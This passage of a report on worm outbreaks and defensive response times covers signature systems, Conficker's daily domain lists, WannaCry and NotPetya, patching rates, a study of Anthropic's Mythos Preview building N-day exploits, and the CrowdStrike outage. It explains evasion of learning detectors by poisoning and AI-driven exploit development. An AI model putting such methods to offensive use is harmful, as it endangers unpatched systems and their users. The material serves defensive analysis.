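3. If so, it cuts that traffic into blocks and proposes the blocks that occur most often as signatures.

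It sets block boundaries by content rather than at fixed lengths. With fixed-length blocks, a worm's author could insert a single byte and shift every later block, so no two copies would match.

Ten minutes would have been soon enough for Code Red but too late for Slammer, which also used a type of connectionless traffic that Autograph did not examine. Running the system more often makes it more likely to produce signatures that shut out legitimate users, because the worm accounts for little of the traffic early in an outbreak and the most common block of data may come from something harmless. Kim and Karp regard this trade-off between speed and accuracy as fundamental, although they could speed up detection by letting monitors at different sites share what they saw.

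The copies of a polymorphic worm may not share any long block of bytes. Polygraph, which another group presented in 2005, so built each signature from several short pieces, such as the parts of a message that a worm must keep to trigger the flaw. A signature could require all the pieces, require them in a certain order, or give each a score. Costa and colleagues note that none of these three types worked best for every worm, and all could produce false alarms. *PWC* adds that Polygraph took too long to generate its signatures.

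### Feeding the learner false examples

A system that learns from suspicious traffic lets the attacker supply its training examples. Costa and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. The attacker can send fake suspicious traffic along with the real worm, so the system finds no reliable pattern. Researchers showed in 2006 that this could stop Polygraph from producing useful signatures. The attacker can also send ordinary-looking traffic to a decoy machine that treats everything it receives as hostile. The system then writes a signature that matches legitimate traffic, and the defenders' filters block their own users. Host isolation has the same weakness, since an attacker who scans under a forged address can get an innocent machine blocked.

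Vigilante avoids the problem by requiring proof that an attack works. A few detector machines run the vulnerable software and track where data from the network goes inside it. If such data is about to take control of the program, the detector records the attack and sends the recording to other machines as an alert. Each recipient replays the attack in a sealed-off copy of the software. If the attack works, the flaw is real, and the recipient works out which conditions a message must meet to reach the flaw and generates a filter from them. A forged alert fails the replay and uses only a little of the recipient's computing time.

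Using five linked machines, Costa and colleagues measured the time from a worm's arrival at a detector to a vulnerable machine's verification of the alert. It took 79 milliseconds for Slammer, 305 for Blaster and 3,044 for Code Red. Once a machine has verified the alert, it can pause the vulnerable program while it builds the filter. Slammer took 9 to 14 seconds to spread from one victim to the next, so the defence would have been faster even if the alert took a few seconds to cross the internet.

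In a simulation where one vulnerable machine in a thousand was a detector, all three worms infected less than 5 per cent of the rest, even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. The worms were contained because a worm that picks targets at random reaches about 1,000 vulnerable machines before it hits a detector, or 1.3 per cent of the 75,000 machines vulnerable to Slammer. Alerts then reached nearly every machine in about 2.5 seconds. Protection weakened when the simulated worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer or began with 10,000 infected machines.

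Vigilante's detectors made the software they monitored 38 to 51 times slower, so they could run only on dedicated machines. The filter for Slammer caught every possible variation of the attack, but the filters for Blaster and Code Red missed some. If a worm switched to a different flaw, defenders would need a new alert, which might still take only seconds. Vigilante would not detect an intruder who logged in with a stolen password, because the monitored software would be working as designed.

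### Looking files up and watching what they do

Antivirus companies tried to reduce the distribution delay by keeping some of their detection data on their own servers. By February 2009, McAfee's consumer product by default sent short file fingerprints over the internet for checking, according to the testing organisation AV-Comparatives (2009). Once the company has classified a file, any connected machine can look up the result without waiting for an update.

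The analysis itself takes as long as before, and a repacked copy has a new fingerprint. Oberheide and colleagues point out that if the fingerprint is an ordinary checksum, changing a single byte of the program is enough to change it. Their own system, CloudAV, sent every program it had not seen before to a central service, which scanned it before allowing it to run. The average scan took 1.3 seconds per product. This was practical because new programs are rare. Fifty machines in a university computer lab started programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different ones. Frequent repacking therefore works against the attacker to some extent, since every new copy is scanned. The scanners still have to recognise the copy as malware, however, and all ten together missed 12 per cent of the malware less than a day old.

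CloudAV also kept the files it scanned. When a new signature arrived, it could rescan them and list every machine that had already run the malware. This spares defenders a search of the whole network, though it does not prevent the infections.

Behavioural detection looks for actions that malware must perform, which are harder to change than the bytes in its file. Jhi and colleagues built a worm detector that runs on every machine in a company and counts connection attempts to unfamiliar addresses. When the rate passes a threshold, it blocks the machine's outgoing connections, in some cases after only four attempts, and warns the other machines. It then rechecks the blocked machine every second and releases it if the rate has dropped. After 30 failed checks, it isolates the machine and reports it for further handling. In the experiments, it never isolated a healthy machine.

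The threshold is the weak point. Jhi and colleagues found that most machines in the traffic they studied contacted fewer than 15 different addresses a second, which they contrasted with more than 100 for Code Red. But Moore and colleagues had measured about 11 for Code Red, which is within the normal range. Counting only unfamiliar addresses makes worms easier to distinguish from healthy machines, which mostly return to the same addresses. Even then, an attacker can keep a worm under the threshold by lowering its scanning rate, though it will spread more slowly.

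## Conficker, 2008 to 2010: a worm rewritten to answer its defenders

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Its author changed how the program worked, apparently in response to what defenders were doing, whereas Storm's makers kept disguising the same program. Conficker's author was still unidentified in 2010 and may have been several people. The known dates of both sides' moves make it possible to estimate how long a human author needs to get around a defence.

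Microsoft patched the flaw on 23 October 2008 without waiting for its monthly release because attack code was already circulating, according to its report *The story of Conficker* (2009). The worm arrived four weeks later. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites measurements from SRI International, a non-profit research institute. At 6 p.m. on 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing SRI's monitor. By nine the next morning, the rate was 115,000 an hour. One security company estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

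| Version | First seen | Main changes | Defensive move before it | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Attacked the Windows flaw; looked for instructions at 250 web addresses a day | Microsoft's patch, 23 October | 29 |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Also spread through USB drives and weak passwords; disabled antivirus software; carried a location file that A had downloaded | Loss of access to that file | Unknown |
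| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Accepted new programs sent directly to the infected machine | Announcement that defenders were blocking the addresses, 12 February | 4 |
| C | 4 March 2009 | Raised the list to 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April; let infected machines update each other | The same announcement | 20 |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Installed a spam program and fake antivirus software | Blocking of C's addresses, 1 April | 6 |

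The letters are SRI's. Microsoft calls B++ "C" and calls C "D".

### A new list of names every day

Infected machines are of little use to criminals who cannot send them new programs. If a worm always contacts the same server, defenders can shut that server down and cut off every machine at once. Conficker instead calculated a fresh list of domain names (web addresses) each day. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, worked out the steps from version A's code:

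1. The infected machine gets the date from one of six well-known websites, such as Google or Yahoo.
2. It feeds the date into a random number generator. All machines use the same date, so they all get the same numbers.
3. It turns the numbers into 250 names of 5 to 11 letters, ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz.
4. It tries all the names, and repeats this every three hours. If a server at one of them offers a program, the machine runs it only if it carries the author's digital signature.

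Defenders had to hold all 250 names, because the author could reach the whole network by registering any one of them. But the list depended only on the date, so once researchers had the code they could calculate the names months ahead. They registered names before the author did and pointed them at their own servers, which recorded the machines that connected. The signature check prevented them from using these servers to send out a cure.

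The security company FireEye had tried the same method in November 2008 against Srizbi, a network of infected machines that sent spam. It worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer pay for the names and Srizbi's owners regained control. The effort against Conficker risked failing for the same reason. Version B added its own list, which brought the total to 500 names a day, and Microsoft put the cost of registering them at thousands of dollars a day.

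### Nobody could order the names blocked

By late January 2009, a company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, largely at its own expense. On 28 January it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). On 3 February ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and the companies that run the main registries met in Atlanta. A registry keeps the list of all names with a given ending and can block a name without anyone buying it. Three companies ran the registries for all five endings that version A used, which made agreement much easier.

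The Chinese registry, which runs the .cn ending that version B had added, agreed soon after a local holiday. On 12 February the partners announced what became the Conficker Working Group, and they had already secured every name for the next ten days. The announcement came 15 days after the request to ICANN but 78 days after version A began contacting its names. The delay seems to have done little harm, because Porras and colleagues had found no confirmed case of the worm's author using the names.

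No member could give orders to the rest. ICANN could waive fees and contract terms for the registries of general endings such as .com, but it had to ask the national registries for help. Each registry could block names only under its own ending. Microsoft could offer a patch and, from 11 January, a removal tool, but could not make anyone install them. Internet providers could contact infected customers, but the group had no organised way to reach the providers. Police forces put people on the mailing list without formally joining the work, and the US government's computer emergency team did not join the list until mid-March.

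Most of the group's members were volunteers with other jobs. One of them told The Rendon Group that nobody could be forced to do anything, "because they'd quit".

### From 500 names to 50,000

Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) report in *Conficker C Analysis* that version C began spreading on the evening of 4 March, Pacific time. They found it on 6 March and published their analysis on 8 March. From 1 April, version C would generate 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had four weeks to persuade registries, most of which it did not know, to cooperate.

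ICANN had never contacted all the national registries in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, and some led to people with no authority to act. One registry accused it of making threats. Others said that blocking names would break their national rules, or that they needed a court order first. Piscitello notes that when the names change daily, even one day's wait for a court can hinder the response. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) credits ICANN with getting all 110 registries to cooperate by 1 April. The Rendon Group says the vast majority did, but still reports that the working group blocked every name that day.

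A longer list meant that defenders would miss more names. If registries miss one name in 10,000, they miss about one every 20 days when the list has 500 names a day, and five a day when it has 50,000. But each machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, which limited how many machines the author could reach through each missed name. If the author registered one, only 1 per cent of C machines would find it that day, whereas every online B machine would find a missed name that the author had registered from B's list. To reach 63 per cent of C machines in a day, the author would have needed about 100 names.

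The larger list also contained more names that already belonged to someone. The older lists had this problem too. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website might have slowed down or failed under millions of requests. The airline redirected the traffic to the group's servers. Members had to find out whether each owner was legitimate before they could act.

Some members suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy. Version C had a second channel, which *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes. Infected machines searched the internet for each other. When two connected, they compared the version numbers of the latest program each had received, and the machine with the newer one sent it to the other, which checked its signature. One machine with a new program was enough to start an update. There was no name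 or central server to block, and in September 2009 defenders still had no way to hinder this channel. The author used it to distribute version E on 7 April, six days after the group had blocked all of C's names.

### How fast the author replied

The author produced B++ four days after the announcement of 12 February and C 20 days after it. These figures probably understate the author's response time, because Support Intelligence was buying domain names before 28 January and anyone checking which names were free could have noticed. Counting from 28 January gives 19 days for B++ and 35 for C, and the real intervals may be longer still. B++ also may not have been a reply to the blocking. Porras and colleagues thought the author might simply have wanted a more efficient way to send updates, but they called version C a direct retort to the blocking.

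The amount of programming explains part of the difference between the two. B++ changed only three of version B's 297 subroutines and added about 39, and SRI's researchers at first took it for version B repackaged. C was a major rewrite. Porras and colleagues suspected that different programmers had written its simple channel between machines. They suggested the author kept it simple because of time pressure and the risk of releasing untested code to millions of machines. That risk was real, since versions A and B already contained an error that limited their search for victims to a quarter of the internet. C's machines nonetheless searched for each other across the whole internet, perhaps because the author had never noticed the error.

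A finished version also had to reach the infected machines, and blocking domain names made that harder. Machines with version B received C mainly because defenders had left some names unregistered. They missed names on 10 and 17 March through human error. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one passage and three in another; the third may be the one through which C first arrived. Nearly a million machines moved to version C, roughly a third or more of those running B if SRI's estimate of fewer than three million active B machines is right. Neither number is precise. As far as Porras and colleagues knew, no machine with version A had received the update by September.

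The author then wrote a start date of 1 April into C's code, which gave defenders four weeks before the worm began using its new domain names. They needed all of that time, and spent most of it persuading registries. Analysis took little of it, because SRI published its descriptions of B++ and C within two days of obtaining each one, and these were enough to show what the group would have to block. Completely undoing the disguise on C's second channel took SRI about 200 days, until 21 September. If C had started using its new names on the day it appeared, almost none of the national registries would have been ready.

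Malware directed by a model could therefore adapt faster than Conficker did. The worm that Guan and colleagues built doesn't need an author to write, test and deliver new versions. Defenders who take 15 or 28 days to reach an agreement can keep up with an author who takes weeks to respond, but against such a worm they would need the agreement in place before the attack.

### A network cut off but not cleaned up

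For its study "Lessons Learned", the Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group. All but one considered the effort to keep the worm's author from using the network for a major attack at least a qualified success. The members also reviewed the draft, so this is largely the Working Group's view of itself. That view is well supported for versions A and B, except for the machines that moved to C. Most of the machines still on A or B could no longer get instructions through the domain names, which the Working Group kept blocking into 2010.

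The worm's author could still reach machines infected with version C, and used version E on them to show people false virus warnings and sell them a useless program for $50 to $100. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it, and that police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme in 2011. Version E removed itself on 3 May 2009 but left version C in place. No further version had appeared by June 2010, when The Rendon Group finished its study.

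Why the author did nothing worse is unknown. The blocking made it harder, but the publicity may also have deterred the author, and The Rendon Group doubted that the author had tried very hard. Several members thought that a determined author would have found and used a gap in the registrations. The work also tied up people who were needed on other cases. One member believed that Zeus, a rival malware, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker. Some thought the community could have handled two such threats at once, while others were sure it could not.

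Remediation went badly, and some members of the group called it a complete failure. One member said that in February the group had thought it only needed to hold off the worm's author until people patched and cleaned their machines. It did not set up a remediation team until the spring. The Rendon Group estimated that at least five million computers were still infected a year after the outbreak. As with Code Red, such counts are rough because computers' addresses change.

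Asghari and colleagues used records from the group's servers to track the clean-up until September 2014, and allowed for changing addresses when they compared countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 37 per cent a year, halving roughly every 18 months. Infections seemed to decline even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, which suggests that many infections ended only when the owner bought a new machine.

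Several countries had set up national centres to warn owners of infected machines through their internet providers and help them remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centres on the clean-up of Conficker. In Germany, much of the work had taken place before the centre opened. Some providers may also have seen no reason to trouble customers about a worm that no longer received orders. But the infected machines remained vulnerable to other attackers, and some also carried GameoverZeus, later malware whose operators were still active.

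## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017, and patching since: fixes that come or are installed too late

Windows users had four weeks to install a patch before Conficker arrived. In 2017 they had more than eight weeks before WannaCry and fifteen before NotPetya, and both worms still did enormous damage. Both used EternalBlue, attack code that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. It took control of a machine through the Windows file-sharing service without any action by the user. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had obtained the code, published it a month after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited.

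| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry starts to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya starts to spread | 105 |

WannaCry and NotPetya both encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but paying NotPetya's was useless because nobody could decrypt the files. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the policy institute GovAI, links WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. It argues that writing code like EternalBlue is by far the hardest part of building such a worm. Both worms appeared within eleven weeks of EternalBlue becoming public.

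### The web address that stopped WannaCry

Each copy of WannaCry tried to reach a gibberish web address before encrypting any files. If it got a response, it left the files alone. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it for a small fee about seven hours into the outbreak. He wanted to track the worm, much as the Conficker researchers had done, and learned only afterwards that registering the address had stopped it.

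Defenders could not have planned on this. Nobody knows why the worm's authors included the check. Hutchins has pointed to signs in the code that WannaCry got out earlier than intended, and Halstead and Righetti suggest that its authors may have wanted some control over its spread.

WannaCry had infected about 230,000 machines when the address was registered, and a study that Halstead and Righetti cite puts its doubling time at 1.2 hours. At that rate, the total would have been about 730,000 if the address had been registered two hours later, or 70,000 if two hours earlier. These figures are rough. A worm that doubles every 1.2 hours grows only 57-fold in seven hours, so WannaCry must have started on about 4,000 machines or spread faster at first.

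Halstead and Righetti also calculate what might have happened without the check if no patch had existed. About 400 million computers ran the older, vulnerable versions of Windows, and steady doubling would have infected all of them within 13 more hours. They consider this too pessimistic, partly because growth slows as uninfected machines run out. The epidemic equation gives about 200 million infected computers after 13 hours, if nobody disconnects anything.

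A doubling time of 1.2 hours implies that each infected machine took about 1 hour and 44 minutes to find its next victim. Defenders would have had to isolate each machine within that time, about twice as long as they had against Code Red.

The registered address did not protect everyone. Some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked it as malicious. Copies of the worm behind those blocks could not have reached the page, so they would have gone on encrypting files.

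NotPetya had no kill-switch address like WannaCry's, but its creators limited its spread by using EternalBlue only inside networks it had already entered, mainly through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm reached its wider network from there. NotPetya also collected passwords on infected machines and used them to enter patched ones, so one unpatched computer could endanger a network even if all the others were patched.

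### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused $3 billion to $10 billion in damage and WannaCry $1 billion to $4 billion. They ask readers to treat their figures as orders of magnitude.

The higher figure for NotPetya comes from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses that eight companies had reported. They estimated that those companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion in revenue, based on a comparison with similar firms. The total may be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. The lower figure starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 per cent of its annual output. In the news article that reported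 this claim, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

The evidence on WannaCry is weaker still. Halstead and Righetti reach $4 billion by assuming each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which is probably too much because WannaCry did less harm to each machine. They reach $1 billion by scaling up a study that put the loss to English hospitals at about £6 million. A government estimate put the loss to the English health service at £92 million, and scaling that up in proportion to the world economy would give $68 billion.

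By one estimate, a worst-case version of either WannaCry or NotPetya could have cost around $100 billion. Damage doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, and infecting the rest then adds less. Containment therefore prevents the most damage when it happens before that point.

### How quickly owners install patches

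The surveys after Code Red tracked one flaw for six weeks. Much larger studies now track flaws that criminals and spies are known to use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of these flaws, and the telecommunications company Verizon reports each year how fast organisations fix them. Verizon's 2026 report covers 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, according to SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The patching figures come from a separate sample of more than 13,000 organisations, which CyberScoop describes.

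Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, supplied Verizon with patching records. It counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's results.

| Measure, for flaws in CISA's catalogue | Sample | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that organisations fixed completely | Over 13,000 organisations in 2025 | 38% | 26% |
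| Median time to fix a flaw completely | The same | 32 days | 43 days |
| Instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 296 million in 2024, 527 million in 2025 | 27% | 35% |
| Median time from detecting an instance to closing it | The same | 9 days | 9 days |

The medians of 43 and 9 days probably differ because they measure different things. An organisation may fix most machines in a week or two but need another month for the last few, and it has not completely fixed the flaw until then. The 9-day median presumably also leaves out instances that nobody closed.

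The survival figures allow a rough estimate of a patch's half-life, the time in which owners fix half of the vulnerable instances. If they worked at a constant rate, 35 per cent open after 28 days would mean a half-life of

28 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.35) ≈ 18.5 days

compared with about 15 days in 2024. The actual rate is uneven. Verizon's report, as runZero quotes it, found that organisations at their best fix 30 to 40 per cent of instances in the first week. At the other end, 9 per cent of the 2025 instances, or about 47 million, remained open with no sign of a fix.

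Organisations slowed down even though they closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year. The number to close grew by 78 per cent. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools cannot close the gap and that companies need automatic patching. Qualys sells products for automatic patching, so readers should be more cautious about this conclusion than about the counts.

Patching also slows a worm that tries random addresses, because fewer of its targets are vulnerable. If owners have patched 65 per cent of the machines, the worm spreads about a third as fast as it would have on the day the patch was released, and defenders have nearly three times as long to contain it. Defenders lose most of this advantage if the attack comes within hours of the patch, and all of it if the attack comes before the patch is released.

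### What a negative time to exploit means

The mean time to exploit fell to about minus seven days in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Mandiant's earlier figures as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

A few very early attacks can pull the mean below zero even when attackers first use most of the flaws after their patches. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws five days after their patches and a tenth flaw 115 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, but the owners had five days to act on nine of the ten flaws. The mean also covers only flaws with a known attack, and attackers never use most published flaws.

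The date of the first attack is also a poor guide to when most victims are attacked. The NSA was using EternalBlue before Microsoft knew of the flaw, so the flaw's time to exploit was negative, yet WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the patch. Mandiant saw something similar in 2025, when at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patch and three more did so afterwards. Patching quickly would have protected organisations from the three later groups, though not from the earlier ones, so the negative mean time to exploit is no reason to patch more slowly.

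### Fourteen days and 22 seconds

When attackers get in before a patch exists, defenders have to limit the damage by detecting them. In Mandiant's investigations, the median dwell time, or how long an intruder goes undetected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who took IT jobs under false identities. Such intruders often stay hidden for months, so the increase may reflect a different mix of cases rather than slower detection everywhere.

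Organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days to do so. When an outsider had to tell them, the median was 25 days, up from 11 the year before. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that spies install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find BRICKSTORM, they can no longer see how the intruder got in or what else the intruder reached.

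The 22-second median is the time between one criminal group's break-in and a second group's gaining access. It does not measure the time until data is stolen or encrypted, so it is not the deadline for defenders to prevent either. In 2022 the first group usually sold its access later, but by 2025 it often installed the second group's malware during the break-in. Mandiant found that one group had passed access to another in 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

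The second group can return at any time. In one 2025 case it began working in the network about 70 minutes after the first infection, and later destroyed backups and encrypted servers. Isolating the first machine within an hour would have stopped that attack. Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, although a team that receives hundreds a day would probably have to automate the first response.

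### From a patch to a working attack in hours

These figures mostly describe attacks by people working at human speed. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the change prevents and write code to attack machines that haven't installed the patch. This used to take weeks, and few people had the skill to do it. In a sample of 25 flaws that Mandiant analysed in 2020, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

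Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how fast Anthropic's models could do the same work in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. The strongest model they tested was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The researchers gave it 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites, and 21 for the core of Windows. It had no internet access and made three attempts at each task.

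| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first one | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working attacks | 8 | 8 |
| Source code available | Yes | No |

The first working Firefox attack took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. The eight Windows attacks cost $15,700 in computing fees, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic's public models did much worse, even with their safeguards turned off. The best of them, Opus 4.8, produced two Firefox attacks and none for Windows.

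These were not complete attacks on a victim. The Firefox tests ran on one component outside the browser, and the Windows flaws help only an intruder who can already run programs on the machine. The times come from the fastest successful attempts, so an attacker who made one attempt at a time would usually need longer. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even if the reported times were ten times too short, the work would still take days instead of weeks.

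Attackers can start work on a flaw before users can get the fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes each fix in its source code before shipping it to users, and for these 18 flaws the median gap was 19 days. The model had its first working attack 18 days before Mozilla released the version that fixed the flaw. Microsoft's automatic service for companies takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight Windows attacks before any of those machines received the patch.

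Attackers outside the laboratory also move within hours. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that scanners were looking for vulnerable copies of PraisonAI, a program for running AI agents, less than four hours after a flaw in it was published. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm also attacked newly published flaws. An organisation that fixes 30 to 40 per cent of instances in a week has fixed only about 3 per cent after 12 hours.

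### More flaws than people can fix

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do, but people still have to confirm them and write and release the fixes. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. According to Intelligibberish, the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws in the first month, and developers patched fewer than 1 per cent of them in that month. This is a short test, since developers often need more than a month to fix a single flaw. But at 100 a month, 10,000 fixes would take more than eight years.

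Smaller projects have had to turn reports away. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, links the closure of two programmes that rewarded people for reporting flaws to an unsustainable backlog. One belonged to cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the other, run through the company HackerOne, covered open-source software in general.

How long a fix takes therefore depends on much more than writing code. A recent example is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers found the flaws in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so the developers left them unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and over several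 months the two arranged for the largest web hosts to receive fixes before the public release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October | Public release of the patch; widespread attempts begin soon afterwards |
| 27 October | CISA and researchers confirm successful attacks |
| 29 October | Deadline for US federal agencies to deal with the flaws |
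| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete PHP2Shell fix |

The dates of the first attempts come from Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, but Whittaker reports no initial wave of mass break-ins. Both accounts can be true, because an attempt can fail and the biggest hosts already had the fix. Whittaker also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported the first confirmed successes six days after the release.

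Early access seems to have helped, although it covered only organisations large enough to be in the group. Many other servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Owners who had patched promptly in October had to patch again in November, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and experienced forecasters about a similar head start for AI models. Vetted defenders would get a powerful model four months before its developer released it for anyone to download. The typical respondent expected this to reduce the damage from worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough. The patching records support their doubt. Defenders could use the time to find and fix flaws, but system owners would still take much longer to install some of the fixes.

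### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its patching rules for US civilian agencies, partly because AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack (CISA 2026). Under the old rules, according to Automox, agencies had 15 days to fix flaws in systems connected to the internet and about two weeks to fix any flaw listed in CISA's catalogue. The shortest deadline is now three calendar days.

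CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the text of the new directive, sets deadlines by four questions:

1. Can anyone on the internet reach the machine?
2. Is the flaw in the catalogue of those that attackers are known to use?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attack give partial or total control of the machine?

Most organisations take far longer than three days, so the directive lets agencies postpone less urgent work. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, Paubox reports. This focus makes the deadline more realistic, but it depends on CISA's predictions of which flaws are dangerous. Xiao and colleagues found that such predictions can be wrong. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws they studied as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but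 Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. A hurried update can also disable the machines it should protect, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

The directive does not bind private companies, but FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires cloud providers that serve the government to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

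A deadline for installing patches also cannot help before a patch exists. For PHP2Shell, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported a deadline eight days after the patch and twelve days after the first known exploitation attempts. The June directive accounts for this by requiring agencies, in the most serious cases, to check whether an intruder entered before they installed the patch, since patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

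## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024: what a fast response can break

When defenders distribute an update faster, there is less time to notice that it is faulty. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had hit 8.5 million machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. By comparison, WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in its first seven hours.

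### Two ways to send an update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each machine to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first is a new version of the sensor, which CrowdStrike puts through automated and manual tests, then releases to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

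The other kind, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, is a set of rules describing suspicious behaviour. The sensor reads the rules and reports or blocks whatever matches. Testing and releasing a new sensor takes too long when attackers have just changed their methods, so CrowdStrike sent out new rules separately. An automatic checker examined them, but no trial group received them first and customers could not delay them. Even customers who had chosen to keep an older sensor got the rules of 19 July if it was version 7.11 or later.

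CrowdStrike stresses that these rules are configuration data, not program code, but a program can also crash on data it wasn't written to handle.

### Seventy-eight minutes, then ten days

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. Version 7.11 of the sensor had introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. These rules could test 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a particular 21st value. In trying to read it, the sensor read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed too.

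| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases sensor version 7.11, which contains the miscount |
| 5 March | The new type of rule passes a stress test, and CrowdStrike releases the first one |
| 8 to 24 April | Three more rules of this type go out and work |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases two more, one of them faulty |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty update |
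| 29 July | About 99 per cent of Windows sensors are online again |

The checker was also written for 21 values, so it passed the faulty rule. CrowdStrike had not tested the rule in the sensor itself, and relied on the checker, the stress test in March and the success of the four earlier rules. The sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of an exchange between programs, so a trial on one machine would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. The staged release of version 7.11 had not exposed it because no rule yet tested the 21st value.

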